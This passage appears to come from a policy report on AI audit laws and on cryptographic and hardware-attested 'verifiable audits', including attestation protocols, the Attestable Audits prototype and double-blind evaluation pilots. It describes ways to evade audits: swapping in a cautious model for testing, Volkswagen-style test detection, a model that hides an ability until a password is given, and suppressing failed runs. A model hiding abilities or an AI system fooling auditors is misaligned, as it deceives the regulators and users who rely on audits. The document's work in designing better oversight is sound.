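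AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must register first. The final text, published by CalMatters, requires registered auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so its drafters evidently foresaw that there might be none. Auditors must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, although they may redact trade secrets. Their reports must include the documentation behind the results and disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This information would help an official judge how far to trust a report, but the law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company and does not provide for routinely sending it to the state.

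New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. California's earlier law on frontier models, SB 53, also requires this explanation. Latham & Watkins calls the requirement a commitment that the company describes for itself rather than a duty to undergo an audit. A developer could presumably comply by explaining that it makes little use of third parties.

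The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, and AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The heads of leading companies have also committed to evaluations by independent third parties, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Such promises may well produce good audits, but breaking one does not violate an audit law. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require testing.

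### A hiring law with a compliance record

None of these laws has yet produced a record of compliance, but New York City's Local Law 144, which is older and narrower, has. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, and it covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that relies on such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

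In the central calculation, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Nobody can calculate a true compliance rate from these figures, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing was breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring to fall under the law, and one that uses no such tool has nothing to publish.

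New York City had trouble identifying non-compliant companies. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 report on the city's enforcement, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The city lacked information about who was using the software, and apparently the people or persistence to find out. Nothing in this record suggests that it lacked a technical tool, since the test requires only a few divisions. A law requiring employers to declare whether they used such software would have removed much of the uncertainty without any new technology. Cities in Illinois may be unable to pass such a law. SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

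### Political will, staff and money

Local Law 144 supports a different explanation for the gap between policy and implementation, which is that the main obstacles are a lack of political will, staff and money. If so, technical research is a distraction, or a convenient reason to delay enforcing the rules.

The recent laws offer some support for this view. New York's legislators chose not to require audits, although Illinois's did. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough to fall under the audit rule, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. Public opinion doesn't explain the caution, since about three in four Californians said in a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring of 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models.

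CalMatters records that an early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. A later version replaced this with a state commission that, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have written minimum AI audit standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety. The final law drops the commission and has an existing agency identify standards with the help of working groups. The drafts alone don't show whether legislators gave way to opposition or realized that nobody could yet write the standards.

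Staff shortages contribute mainly to regulators' lack of information. The 2024 position paper devotes half its argument to them. It cites a survey published in 2017, in which less than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government and over 65% went to private companies. It also gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software was later implicated in two crashes. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the software, so the agency classed it as low-risk and did not scrutinize it more closely, even though tests for aircraft software existed.

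Hiring outside auditors only partly solves this. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit. Funding would help train both groups. Regulators also badly need independent tests of auditors' tools, and funding would pay for those tests too.

Even a willing and well-funded regulator would run into technical limits. Illinois was willing to require audits, but its law had to fall back on "generally accepted" standards. Hiring more inspectors would not by itself make an evaluation measure the danger it is supposed to measure. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who is sympathetic to outside assessment, warns in the Jefferson Public Radio report that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment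 only because the law requires it. A stricter law can raise that minimum only if its drafters can describe a better assessment that auditors are able to carry out.

Secrecy also limits what regulators can check, even when they have enough money. Suppose that in 2028 Illinois hires 50 excellent engineers and obtains every audit report in full. The engineers could question the auditor and read the company's records. But if the auditor had tested the model on the company's own servers, with no notes or copies allowed, the engineers would still have trouble establishing which model had answered the questions. They could demand the weights and repeat the test, but the company would object that each extra copy gives thieves another target. Other states, customers and foreign governments would want the same assurance, and the company could not reasonably give the weights to all of them.

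## What makes an audit verifiable, and the argument for it

A verifiable audit is meant to give customers and other governments that assurance without giving them the company's model weights. It grew out of the broader idea of a verifiable claim, which could be about almost anything an AI company says about itself.

### From verifiable claims to verifiable audits

By 2020 more than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) called on developers to make verifiable claims as well, which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. Their examples range from a promise to follow a stated data-handling protocol to a promise to act in society's interests. An inspector with the right records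 could catch a company breaking its data protocol, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that a company had failed to act in society's interests.

In computer science, formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues expected few claims about AI development to reach that level of certainty, and asked only for better evidence than companies were giving. Their model was air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technology and institutions behind airline safety rather than its publicity. Their ten recommendations separately included research on third-party audits and security features for AI chips. The auditor would see the company's secrets and check its claims, and the public would trust the auditor because a false report would ruin the auditor's reputation.

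*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* combined audits with secure hardware in 2024, so that outsiders could check the auditor's work as well as the company's. Reuel and colleagues describe a two-stage process. The developer first loads the whole system that produces replies, including any filters, into a cluster of protected computers. When the auditor has finished testing, the cluster issues a certificate that identifies exactly what the auditor examined, and a public registry stores it. Later, a user of the chatbot can request a matching certificate with each reply. If the developer has changed anything, the certificates will not match. This is firmer evidence than most of what was discussed in 2020, but it shows only whether the system is the one the auditor examined.

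Reuel and colleagues list several obstacles. Companies may change their systems more often than auditors can test them, and even a harmless update would break the match. All testing and use would have to take place on protected computers, and the cost would limit the method to a few critical systems. Users would also need a simple warning, like the one a browser displays when a website has no valid security certificate. It was also unclear whether a dishonest auditor could use the process to steal the weights.

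Research has since continued on both halves of the idea. In 2025, after observing that audits still relied on contracts or manual processes, Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues returned to the human side with the assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Six separate claims

"This audit is verifiable" can mean up to six things, and a tool may establish only some of them. The table shows how each could be false under the 3% rule for toxic replies.

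| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The auditor tested the model named in the report | The provider supplied a more cautious model |
| The auditor ran the agreed test | The auditor used easier prompts or an old scoring program |
| The test ran as stated | The software stopped after 800 prompts and counted the rest as harmless |
| The report gives the result unaltered | Someone changed 34 toxic replies to 24 |
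| Customers are using the same model | The provider replaced the model a week later |
| The test measures what the rule is about | All the prompts were in English, but most users write in Spanish |

A single good record can settle what the auditor tested, how, and with what result, because these are facts about a finished event. The model customers are using can change overnight, so evidence of which one it is has to be renewed for as long as the model is on sale. No record can settle whether 1,000 English prompts are a fair test of a chatbot for Spanish speakers, because that is a question about language and people.

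The six security goals that Schnabl and colleagues set for their prototype only partly match this list. Three tie the result to a particular model, to a particular test, and to the replies that users later receive. The others are confidentiality, openness about how the protected computer was set up, and preventing anything from one user's session from carrying over to the next. These matter for a working system, but none of the six concerns whether the test is good. An official who hears that a tool meets all six still has to ask about that separately.

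A company can also mislead people with unaltered results. Because scores vary from run to run, a model close to the 3% limit may fail once and then pass. If it has a one in four chance of passing each run, the chance of at least one pass in five runs is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The company could then publish the best run with a genuine certificate. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the number of runs in advance or make the company disclose every run.

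Many of the errors in the table can happen without dishonesty. Schnabl and colleagues point out that their system would also catch accidents, such as mixing up two audit results or releasing the wrong version of a model. Honest companies therefore have a reason to want that protection.

### Verifiable, transparent, reproducible and valid

An audit is transparent if outsiders can see how the auditor carried it out and what the auditor found. It is reproducible if someone who repeats it gets the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. An audit can have any of these qualities and lack another, although people often use the three words interchangeably.

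If a provider published all 1,000 prompts, all 1,000 replies and the scoring program, the audit would be transparent, but readers would still have to trust the provider's claim that the replies came from the model on sale. A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, could show that a secret model gave fewer than 30 toxic replies to a secret set of prompts, while revealing almost nothing else.

Repeating a test doesn't necessarily verify its result. Two auditors could send the same prompts to a provider's servers and both count 24 toxic replies because the provider recognized their accounts and sent them to a more cautious model than other users get. A result can also be verifiable without being reproducible. If a company tests a model on protected hardware, publishes the signed record and later deletes the model, nobody can run the test again, but anyone can still check the record.

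A result can be easy to reproduce and still mean less than it seems to. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn by writing code in a language for making diagrams. The drawing may be weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because people have posted many animal drawings in that language online and GPT-4 may have trained on them. An auditor could not settle this by repeating the request, but might be able to by inspecting the training data.

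Many good audits today are valid but not verifiable. A skilled team might spend a month trying to provoke a chatbot in several languages and reach a sound judgment of how abusive it is, but outsiders would have only the team's signed report and no way to check it. A regulator who had to choose might well prefer that report to a perfect certificate for the English-only test.

### The argument in six premises

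The case for verifiable audits runs through several papers, which emphasize different parts of it. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. AI rules turn on facts that mainly the provider can observe.
2. Providers, and the auditors they pay, have incentives that make their word insufficient.
3. Trade secrets, security, privacy and the need to keep tests secret rule out full disclosure.
4. Tools can prove the necessary facts without disclosure.
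5. What the tools prove is what the rule is about.
6. Decision-makers can tell a sound tool from an unsound one.

If all six premises are true, regulators have good reason to require verifiable audits and to act on the results. Premises 1 to 3 describe a problem, and according to premises 4 to 6, a particular kind of tool solves it. Someone can consistently accept that the problem is serious but doubt that the tools work.

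### Premise 1: what only the provider can see

Anyone can check compliance with some rules without special tools, such as whether an image generator offers the label that a law requires or whether a company has published its safety framework. The 3% rule is harder to enforce because it depends on which model is producing the replies. Reuel and colleagues note that a product such as ChatGPT is a changing collection of models and filters. The provider can look up which version is running, but a customer sees only the text it produces.

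A regulator could try to get around this by mystery shopping, in which an official opens an ordinary account under a private name, sends the 1,000 prompts and counts the toxic replies. This costs little, and regulators should do it. But it works only after release, when any harm may already have begun. It also puts the prompts on the provider's servers, where a burst of 1,000 provocative prompts from a new account is easy to notice. The provider could also change the model the next day. Mystery shopping can therefore help catch careless companies, but it can't reliably establish that a company is complying.

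Rules that forbid something are especially hard for an outsider to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how countries could check each other's compliance with AI treaties. It notes that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to prove it lacks one. A company faces the same difficulty when it has to show that its chatbot cannot help someone make a nerve agent.

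Premise 1 needs a qualification, because the provider may not know either. According to Harack and colleagues, users often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release. The premise is true of versions, training data and filters, which the provider can look up. It is less true of a model's abilities, because the provider has better access than outsiders but may know little more. A tool that proved every fact the provider knows would not reveal an ability that nobody had found.

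### Premise 2: Volkswagen and the incentive to cheat

In 2015 the public learned that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test. The cars ran their emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) cite the scandal and argue that the same kind of engineered deception is possible in machine-learning systems, whose workings are harder to inspect.

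AI providers have a similar motive. Bucknall and colleagues describe how a system's commercial usefulness can conflict with its performance in an audit, which gives a company reason to submit one version for the audit and sell another. In the invented case, a cautious model might give toxic replies to only 1% of the prompts but refuse so many harmless requests that customers leave. A less cautious model might sell well but fail the test because it gives toxic replies to 5%. If nobody could tell the two apart, the company could submit the cautious model and sell the other.

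One case from another industry cannot show how often AI companies cheat, but premise 2 doesn't depend on cheating being common. A regulator who knew that 19 providers in 20 were honest still couldn't tell which one was not. Honest providers would suffer too, because their rivals could make the same claims while spending less. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues worried about a "race to the bottom", in which developers cut corners on safety because they can't confirm that their competitors aren't doing the same.

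Hiring an outside auditor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors with strong professional and reputational reasons to be truthful. Such auditors exist in other industries, and they weaken premise 2 because the public no longer has to rely only on the provider's word. But if an AI provider deceives an honest auditor, the auditor will still sign a false report.

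The Volkswagen case is also awkward for supporters of verifiable audits. It is good evidence that a manufacturer's word is not enough, but a tamper-proof cryptographic record of the official test would not have caught the cheating. Cars on the road ran the same software as the car in the laboratory, so the software fingerprints would have matched, and the record would have shown, correctly, that the car had passed. University researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust from cars as they drove, with no access to Volkswagen's code.

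### Premise 3: why not just disclose everything?

If providers published their weights and auditors published their tests, anyone could repeat an audit. Bucknall and colleagues attribute both sides' objections to privacy. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. A privacy problem exists when these overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information (R_M) that the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E), so that P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

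Both overlaps can occur under the 3% rule. An auditor who wants to look inside the model needs the weights, which the provider keeps secret. The provider wants to read the auditor's program before giving it access to the weights, in case the program copies them. But the program contains the prompts and the scoring method, which the auditor keeps secret, so neither side can give the other access first without putting its own secrets at risk.

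The provider has several reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in early 2025 at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief could take the trained model in one file. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so improvements in design are valuable too. Evaluators often ask for a version of the model without safeguards, to see the worst it can do, and a company would least like to lose that version. Training data may include people's private messages or other personal information, which data protection law may forbid the company to hand over.

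Evaluators keep their questions secret so that models aren't trained on them, and sometimes because the questions themselves are dangerous, such as those that measure hacking skill. This need for secrecy has already limited which tests evaluators will run. Bucknall and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 was tested on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not the fully secret one, because the secret questions might leak.

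Not every secret deserves protection. Bucknall and colleagues mention that a company may hide its training data to avoid liability for copyright infringement, which is a poor reason for a regulator to accept. Some disclosures would do very little harm, such as an arbitrary number that identifies each version of a model and reveals nothing else. Premise 3 is a reason not to demand full disclosure, but a company that cites it should have to say which secret is at stake and who would misuse it. The premise is much weaker for open-weight models, because the auditor can download the weights and run the secret test on its own computers.

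### Trusting auditors under contract

Finance seems to have solved this problem without cryptography. Financial auditors read contracts, payrolls and bank records that companies would never publish. They must keep these records confidential, both by law and under their agreements with clients, and investors rely on their opinion without seeing the records. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, with third-party auditors who receive "privileged and secured access" to private information. If that worked, disclosure to one trusted firm would be enough, and premise 3 would lose most of its importance.

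This is a good answer for a single regulator in one country. Illinois could license AI auditors, give them full access, and prosecute any who lied or leaked. The state would get most of what it needed from people it could question in person, and it wouldn't have to depend on new technology that few of its officials understood.

The arrangement is less convincing to people outside it. A financial audit covers a year that has ended, but a user wants to know which model is answering today, and an auditor's opinion from March can't establish that in June. People trust inspectors they have never met when they eat in a restaurant or board a plane, so this objection alone would not justify an expensive new system. The objection is strongest when the provider can change the product without anyone noticing.

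Audits that rely on trust work poorly across borders. A foreign regulator cannot discipline an auditor licensed in Illinois, and may suspect that the American government has influenced the report. If the regulator sends its own inspectors, the country being inspected may fear that they will spy. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack him. In their AI example, a foreign inspector with a secret test could check whether a military's model recognizes a certain camouflage pattern, and so discover a weakness in that military's defenses. A confidentiality agreement would not reassure a government about that risk.

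Rival companies are in a similar position. An auditor who has studied one company's training methods may work for its main competitor the following year. Even if a contract forbids the auditor to repeat what they learned, they will still know it. Companies also want to know that their rivals are keeping to the same safety rules, but no company will let a competitor in to check.

Premise 3 therefore holds in a limited form. Full disclosure to everyone who might rely on an audit is impossible, but disclosure to one auditor under contract is often practical. Verifiable audits are most needed between countries, between competitors, and where users need continuing proof of which model they are using. A domestic regulator with strong legal powers may be able to rely on a well-run ordinary audit instead.

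### What premises 4 to 6 require

Premise 4 is that tools can prove the necessary facts without disclosure. To establish it, someone would have to show that a tool can link a model, a test, a run and a result without exposing the weights or the prompts. The tool would also have to work on models of the size that companies sell, at a price they would pay, and withstand attack by the provider, who may own the machine. Protected hardware is vulnerable to such attacks, and Harack and colleagues advise against relying on it when a great power has unrestricted physical access to the device. Some cryptographic proofs avoid this weakness, because the person checking the proof has to trust only their own computer. But Reuel and colleagues reported in 2025 that zero-knowledge methods required so much computation that they would have to become faster to be usable on larger models.

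The tools don't have to be perfect. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1988 that a missile treaty with the Soviet Union could not offer 100% verification. He supported it because its layers of inspection were good enough. An AI audit requires a similar judgment about how much cheating it would miss and how much harm that cheating could do.

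Premise 5 connects the proof to the purpose of the rule. Someone would have to show that a model that passes the test also behaves acceptably with real users, even if its developer has tried to game the test. Harack and colleagues describe a model that hides a dangerous ability unless the user enters a password. As with the Volkswagen cars, the tested version and the version in use would be identical. Scaramuzza and colleagues present cryptographic proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to judge compliance.

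Premise 6 is about whether officials can tell good certificates from bad ones. Suppose two companies offer a regulator certificates marked "verified". One links the weights, the prompts, the run and the result. The other is only a signature on a file of weights and provides no evidence about any test. Someone would have to show that the regulator, or an expert it trusts, would accept the first and reject the second. The expert would also need to find flaws in tools that look sound. Harack and colleagues recommend assuming that any system has security holes unless it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny, and tools for verifiable AI audits are too new to have had that. If officials cannot tell the two certificates apart, providers will have good reason to buy the cheaper one.

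## Audits run inside protected hardware

Running a test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is one of the two main ways to prove that it used the committed files, and it is the closer of the two to everyday use. The auditor's prompts and the provider's weights are loaded into a part of the computer that neither side should be able to look into, and the hardware signs a statement about the software running there. Large cloud companies already rent out machines with this feature, and in 2026 Google let outside evaluators test a commercial Gemini model in a TEE.

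### What the hardware does

Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. A cloud company could therefore copy a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. Engineers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs), also called enclaves, to prevent both.

As Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery. Each time a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts, the chip also creates a separate encryption key, which it uses to encrypt everything the TEE holds in memory and destroys when the TEE stops. The cloud company still controls the rest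 of the machine, but if it inspected the TEE's memory, it would find only encrypted data.

Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) protected one small program and had too little memory for most AI models. Newer ones from Intel, AMD and Amazon protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system and has room for a small language model.

A TEE protects the software inside it, whether or not that software is trustworthy. If the virtual machine accepted remote logins, an administrator could sign in after the audit had begun and change the program. If the program contained an instruction to send the auditor's prompts to the provider, the TEE would carry it out. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend an operating system with the keyboard, screen and remote login disabled, and applications that cannot freely send messages out. Schambach, Arnautov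 and colleagues (2026) write in *ENCLAVEX* that, in a common cloud setup, the administrator of the software that manages the machines can enter a protected virtual machine and read its contents. Their system releases decryption keys only to an application that has itself passed a check.

### Remote attestation

Before anyone sends secrets into a TEE, they need to know what software is running in it. Remote attestation provides this evidence in five steps:

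1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The TEE creates a new pair of keys for receiving encrypted data.
3. The person who wants to check the TEE sends it a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the TEE's new public key and the random number.
5. The person checks the report and, if everything is in order, uses the public key to encrypt the secret data. Only that TEE can decrypt it.

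*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out three checks for the last step. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurements must match a list of approved software, and the random number must be the one the person just sent. Without this last check, somebody could replay an old report from a time when the machine was running the right program.

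A matching hash means little if nobody knows which program it belongs to. Developers can solve this with a reproducible build, in which they publish source code in a form that always compiles to the same file. A regulator could ask a university to compile the published code and compare its hash with the one in the report. If the developer had substituted a different program, one honest expert could expose it by compiling the code and publishing the mismatch. This doesn't work for the lowest layers of software, which Intel and AMD keep secret. Trask and colleagues accept those layers because they are the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot prepare a special version for one victim.

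Attestation is fast. Schambach and colleagues found that checking both the main processor and a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, took about 1.2 seconds on average. It would probably take longer in practice, because they had to skip some checks on their pre-production processors and ran everything on one machine, which avoided network delays.

Bicakci proposes trusted execution environments (TEEs) for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Bicakci is careful to claim only that attestation can show that the declared model processed an unaltered application under the declared scoring rules. It cannot show that the score was fair.

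### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge turned these parts into a complete audit procedure they call Attestable Audits. It has an optional preparation stage, an audit stage and a stage in which people use the model.

The preparation stage is for models too large for the TEE that will run the audit. The provider checks the attestation of a first TEE, then encrypts its model and sends it in. The TEE compresses the model by rounding the weights and computes a hash of both the original and the compressed version. It publishes a signed record linking the two hashes, which gives outsiders evidence that the compressed model came from the original. It then returns the compressed model to the provider in encrypted form.

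Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation of an audit of the full model. This is a further assumption, because the signed record shows how the provider made the compressed model but not that it behaves like the full one. A compressed chatbot could give 28 toxic replies to the 1,000 prompts when the full version would have given 31. A regulator who accepted the approximation would need separate tests of how much compression changes the results.

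For the audit, a new TEE starts and proves what software it is running. The provider sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its encrypted prompts and scoring program. The TEE decrypts them and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from tampering with the rest of the system. It outputs only a single combined result, such as "24 toxic replies". This limits what a dishonest auditor could extract, since one number can't contain the model's weights. However, the auditor never reads the replies and may miss a problem that the scoring program wasn't designed to detect.

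Schnabl and colleagues write that the TEE then signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the audit. In their pseudocode, however, the list of values to be signed includes both hashes but not the result. This is probably a slip, since the other stages include the output. But if a programmer copied the pseudocode exactly, the signature would not protect the score, and an official who saw only a valid signature would not notice the omission.

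The signed record goes into a transparency log, a public list designed to let people detect later changes. In a simple version, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changed an old result from "fail" to "pass", that entry's hash would no longer match the copy in the next entry. Anyone who had saved the latest hash could also detect if someone rewrote the whole chain.

Whoever runs the machine also controls its network connection, and could cut it when a model fails so that the result never reaches the log. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the TEE to log the start of every audit before it receives the model, and by treating a start without a result as a failure until the provider explains it. These records would also expose a company that ran the test five times and published only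 the best score.

In the final stage, people use the audited model. Another TEE downloads the audit record from the log and includes it in its own attestation. It computes the hash of the model the provider loads and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the audited model's. The user sends an encrypted prompt, which the provider can't read, and gets back an encrypted reply with a signature that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. If the reply is abusive, the user can show a regulator what a model that passed its audit produced. This evidence could be more useful than the certificate because it would help regulators find where the audit went wrong.

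### Security goals and remaining trust

The table shows how the design pursues Schnabl and colleagues' six security goals.

| Goal | How the design tries to meet it |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed record contains a hash of the model |
| Audit verifiability | The signed record ties the result to one approved version of the audit |
| Confidentiality | Only the TEE can decrypt the model, the audit and the user's prompts |
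| Transparency | Anyone can inspect and rebuild the basic software that runs in the TEE |
| Statelessness | Each user session starts in a new virtual machine with blank memory and no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | A signature ties each reply to the audited model |

The design should withstand an attacker who can intercept and alter network messages. It should also withstand one with physical access to the machine or administrator privileges, who might copy its memory or return it to an earlier state. Schnabl and colleagues support these claims by reasoning from the design, and they did not report attacking their own prototype. They also leave out some details that a real service would need, such as how to prevent replays and replace old keys. Even with a perfect implementation, a user who sends enough prompts can learn things about the model from its answers.

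All parties still have to trust the hardware maker. Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would normally require the cloud company and the chip maker to work together, which is less likely than one of them cheating alone. That argument doesn't apply to the Cambridge prototype, which used Amazon's TEEs on Amazon's cloud. The provider and the auditor would both have to trust Amazon, although they would no longer have to trust each other.

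### The 2025 prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4 so it would fit into a TEE called AWS Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic language. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a GPU. Speed is measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time.

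| | TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Ordinary processor, same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. The TEE did not cause the loss, since the compressed model scored about the same on ordinary processors. Part of the loss arose because the compressed model sometimes failed to answer with a single letter as instructed. Excluding those responses, it scored 57.4% in the TEE.

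Schnabl and colleagues write that their prototype runs benchmarks at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is misleading because it compares an ordinary processor with a GPU ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The trusted execution environment (TEE) cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 ÷ $0.12), mostly because it ran without a GPU. The TEE was only about 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, but it cost about twice as much because the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large.

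Even so, a small audit of 1,000 replies under the 3% rule would have cost about $9 and taken 23 hours, assuming 150 tokens per reply. A regulator could accept that once a year, especially if the developer paid, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. But the design also requires a TEE to answer every customer's prompt, and at 1.84 tokens per second a customer would wait more than 80 seconds for a 150-token reply. The prototype showed that the procedure worked on a small model, but it was too slow to run a commercial chatbot.

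### Larger models and lower costs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection, such as Nvidia's H100, would cut the overhead to as little as a factor of five. But they noted that protected computing could not yet use several GPUs at once. This was a serious restriction because the largest models don't fit on one GPU.

Protected hardware is no longer limited to one GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs in a single machine, with encrypted links between the GPUs. The largest model had 397 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the Cambridge prototype. Each GPU has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, or roughly 1,460 gigabytes across all eight. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes and leave some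 memory for running it.

Models that need several machines remain a problem because turning on the protection blocks the usual fast route for moving data directly between GPUs in different machines. The data has to take a slower path through the main processors, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. Trask and colleagues describe larger groups of protected machines as future work, and expect the most advanced models to need them.

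Asad and Grunseid measured how much the hardware protection slowed one machine by running the same work with it on and off. When answering prompts, well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed, while standard software without special adjustments lost 30% to 40%. Training a model on eight GPUs took about 10% to 13% longer with the protection on.

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending instructions from the main processor to the GPU. Each instruction took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. One nine-billion-weight model needed about 185 instructions for each step of its reply, so the extra 12.2 microseconds per instruction added about 2.3 milliseconds, lengthening each step from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8. Nearly all of this delay disappears if the software sends the instructions in a batch. Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because the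 hardware has to encrypt it.

Audits may reduce performance by more than the 1% to 3% figure because many benchmarks need only short replies, such as a single letter for a multiple-choice question. In one test on eight GPUs, the performance loss was about 1% with 2,048-token replies but 14% with 256-token replies, because the resource-intensive step of reading the prompt made up more of the total work.

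Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Nvidia, which reports a similar result, sells the chips, so the less favorable figures from Schambach and colleagues are useful. Schambach's team tested an eight-billion-weight model on one Nvidia H200, an older GPU. Protection reduced tokens per second by 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64 together. The 35% reduction is close to what Asad and Grunseid found with standard software. Schambach's team also has commercial ties, but reporting a high overhead doesn't help anyone sell protected computing.

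The two sets of results are compatible, and both are far from a factor of 48. If protection slowed a GPU by 40%, a price of 12 cents per 100,000 tokens would rise to 20 cents. A provider could reasonably object to paying that increase on every customer's prompt, but the increase would be a weak excuse for refusing an annual audit. Both teams measured speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

### Pilots with providers and government institutes

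OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, organized an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a small-scale test of whether the method was practical. The trial tested GPT-2 on five rows of a biology data set. Both were publicly available, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so neither organization had to trust the system with a real secret.

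In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model against confidential prompts. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the provider cannot see the test. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, ran the first evaluation, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, OpenMined and AVERI, describe the design in *Double Blind Evals*.

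Each side also wants to read the other's code before trusting it with secrets, but that code is secret too. Trask and colleagues' design lets each side black out the sensitive parts before showing its code to the other. Software in the TEE then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, which would allow adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. This makes it reasonably certain that the hidden code won't send the auditor's prompts anywhere, and the auditor doesn't have to learn what the code does.

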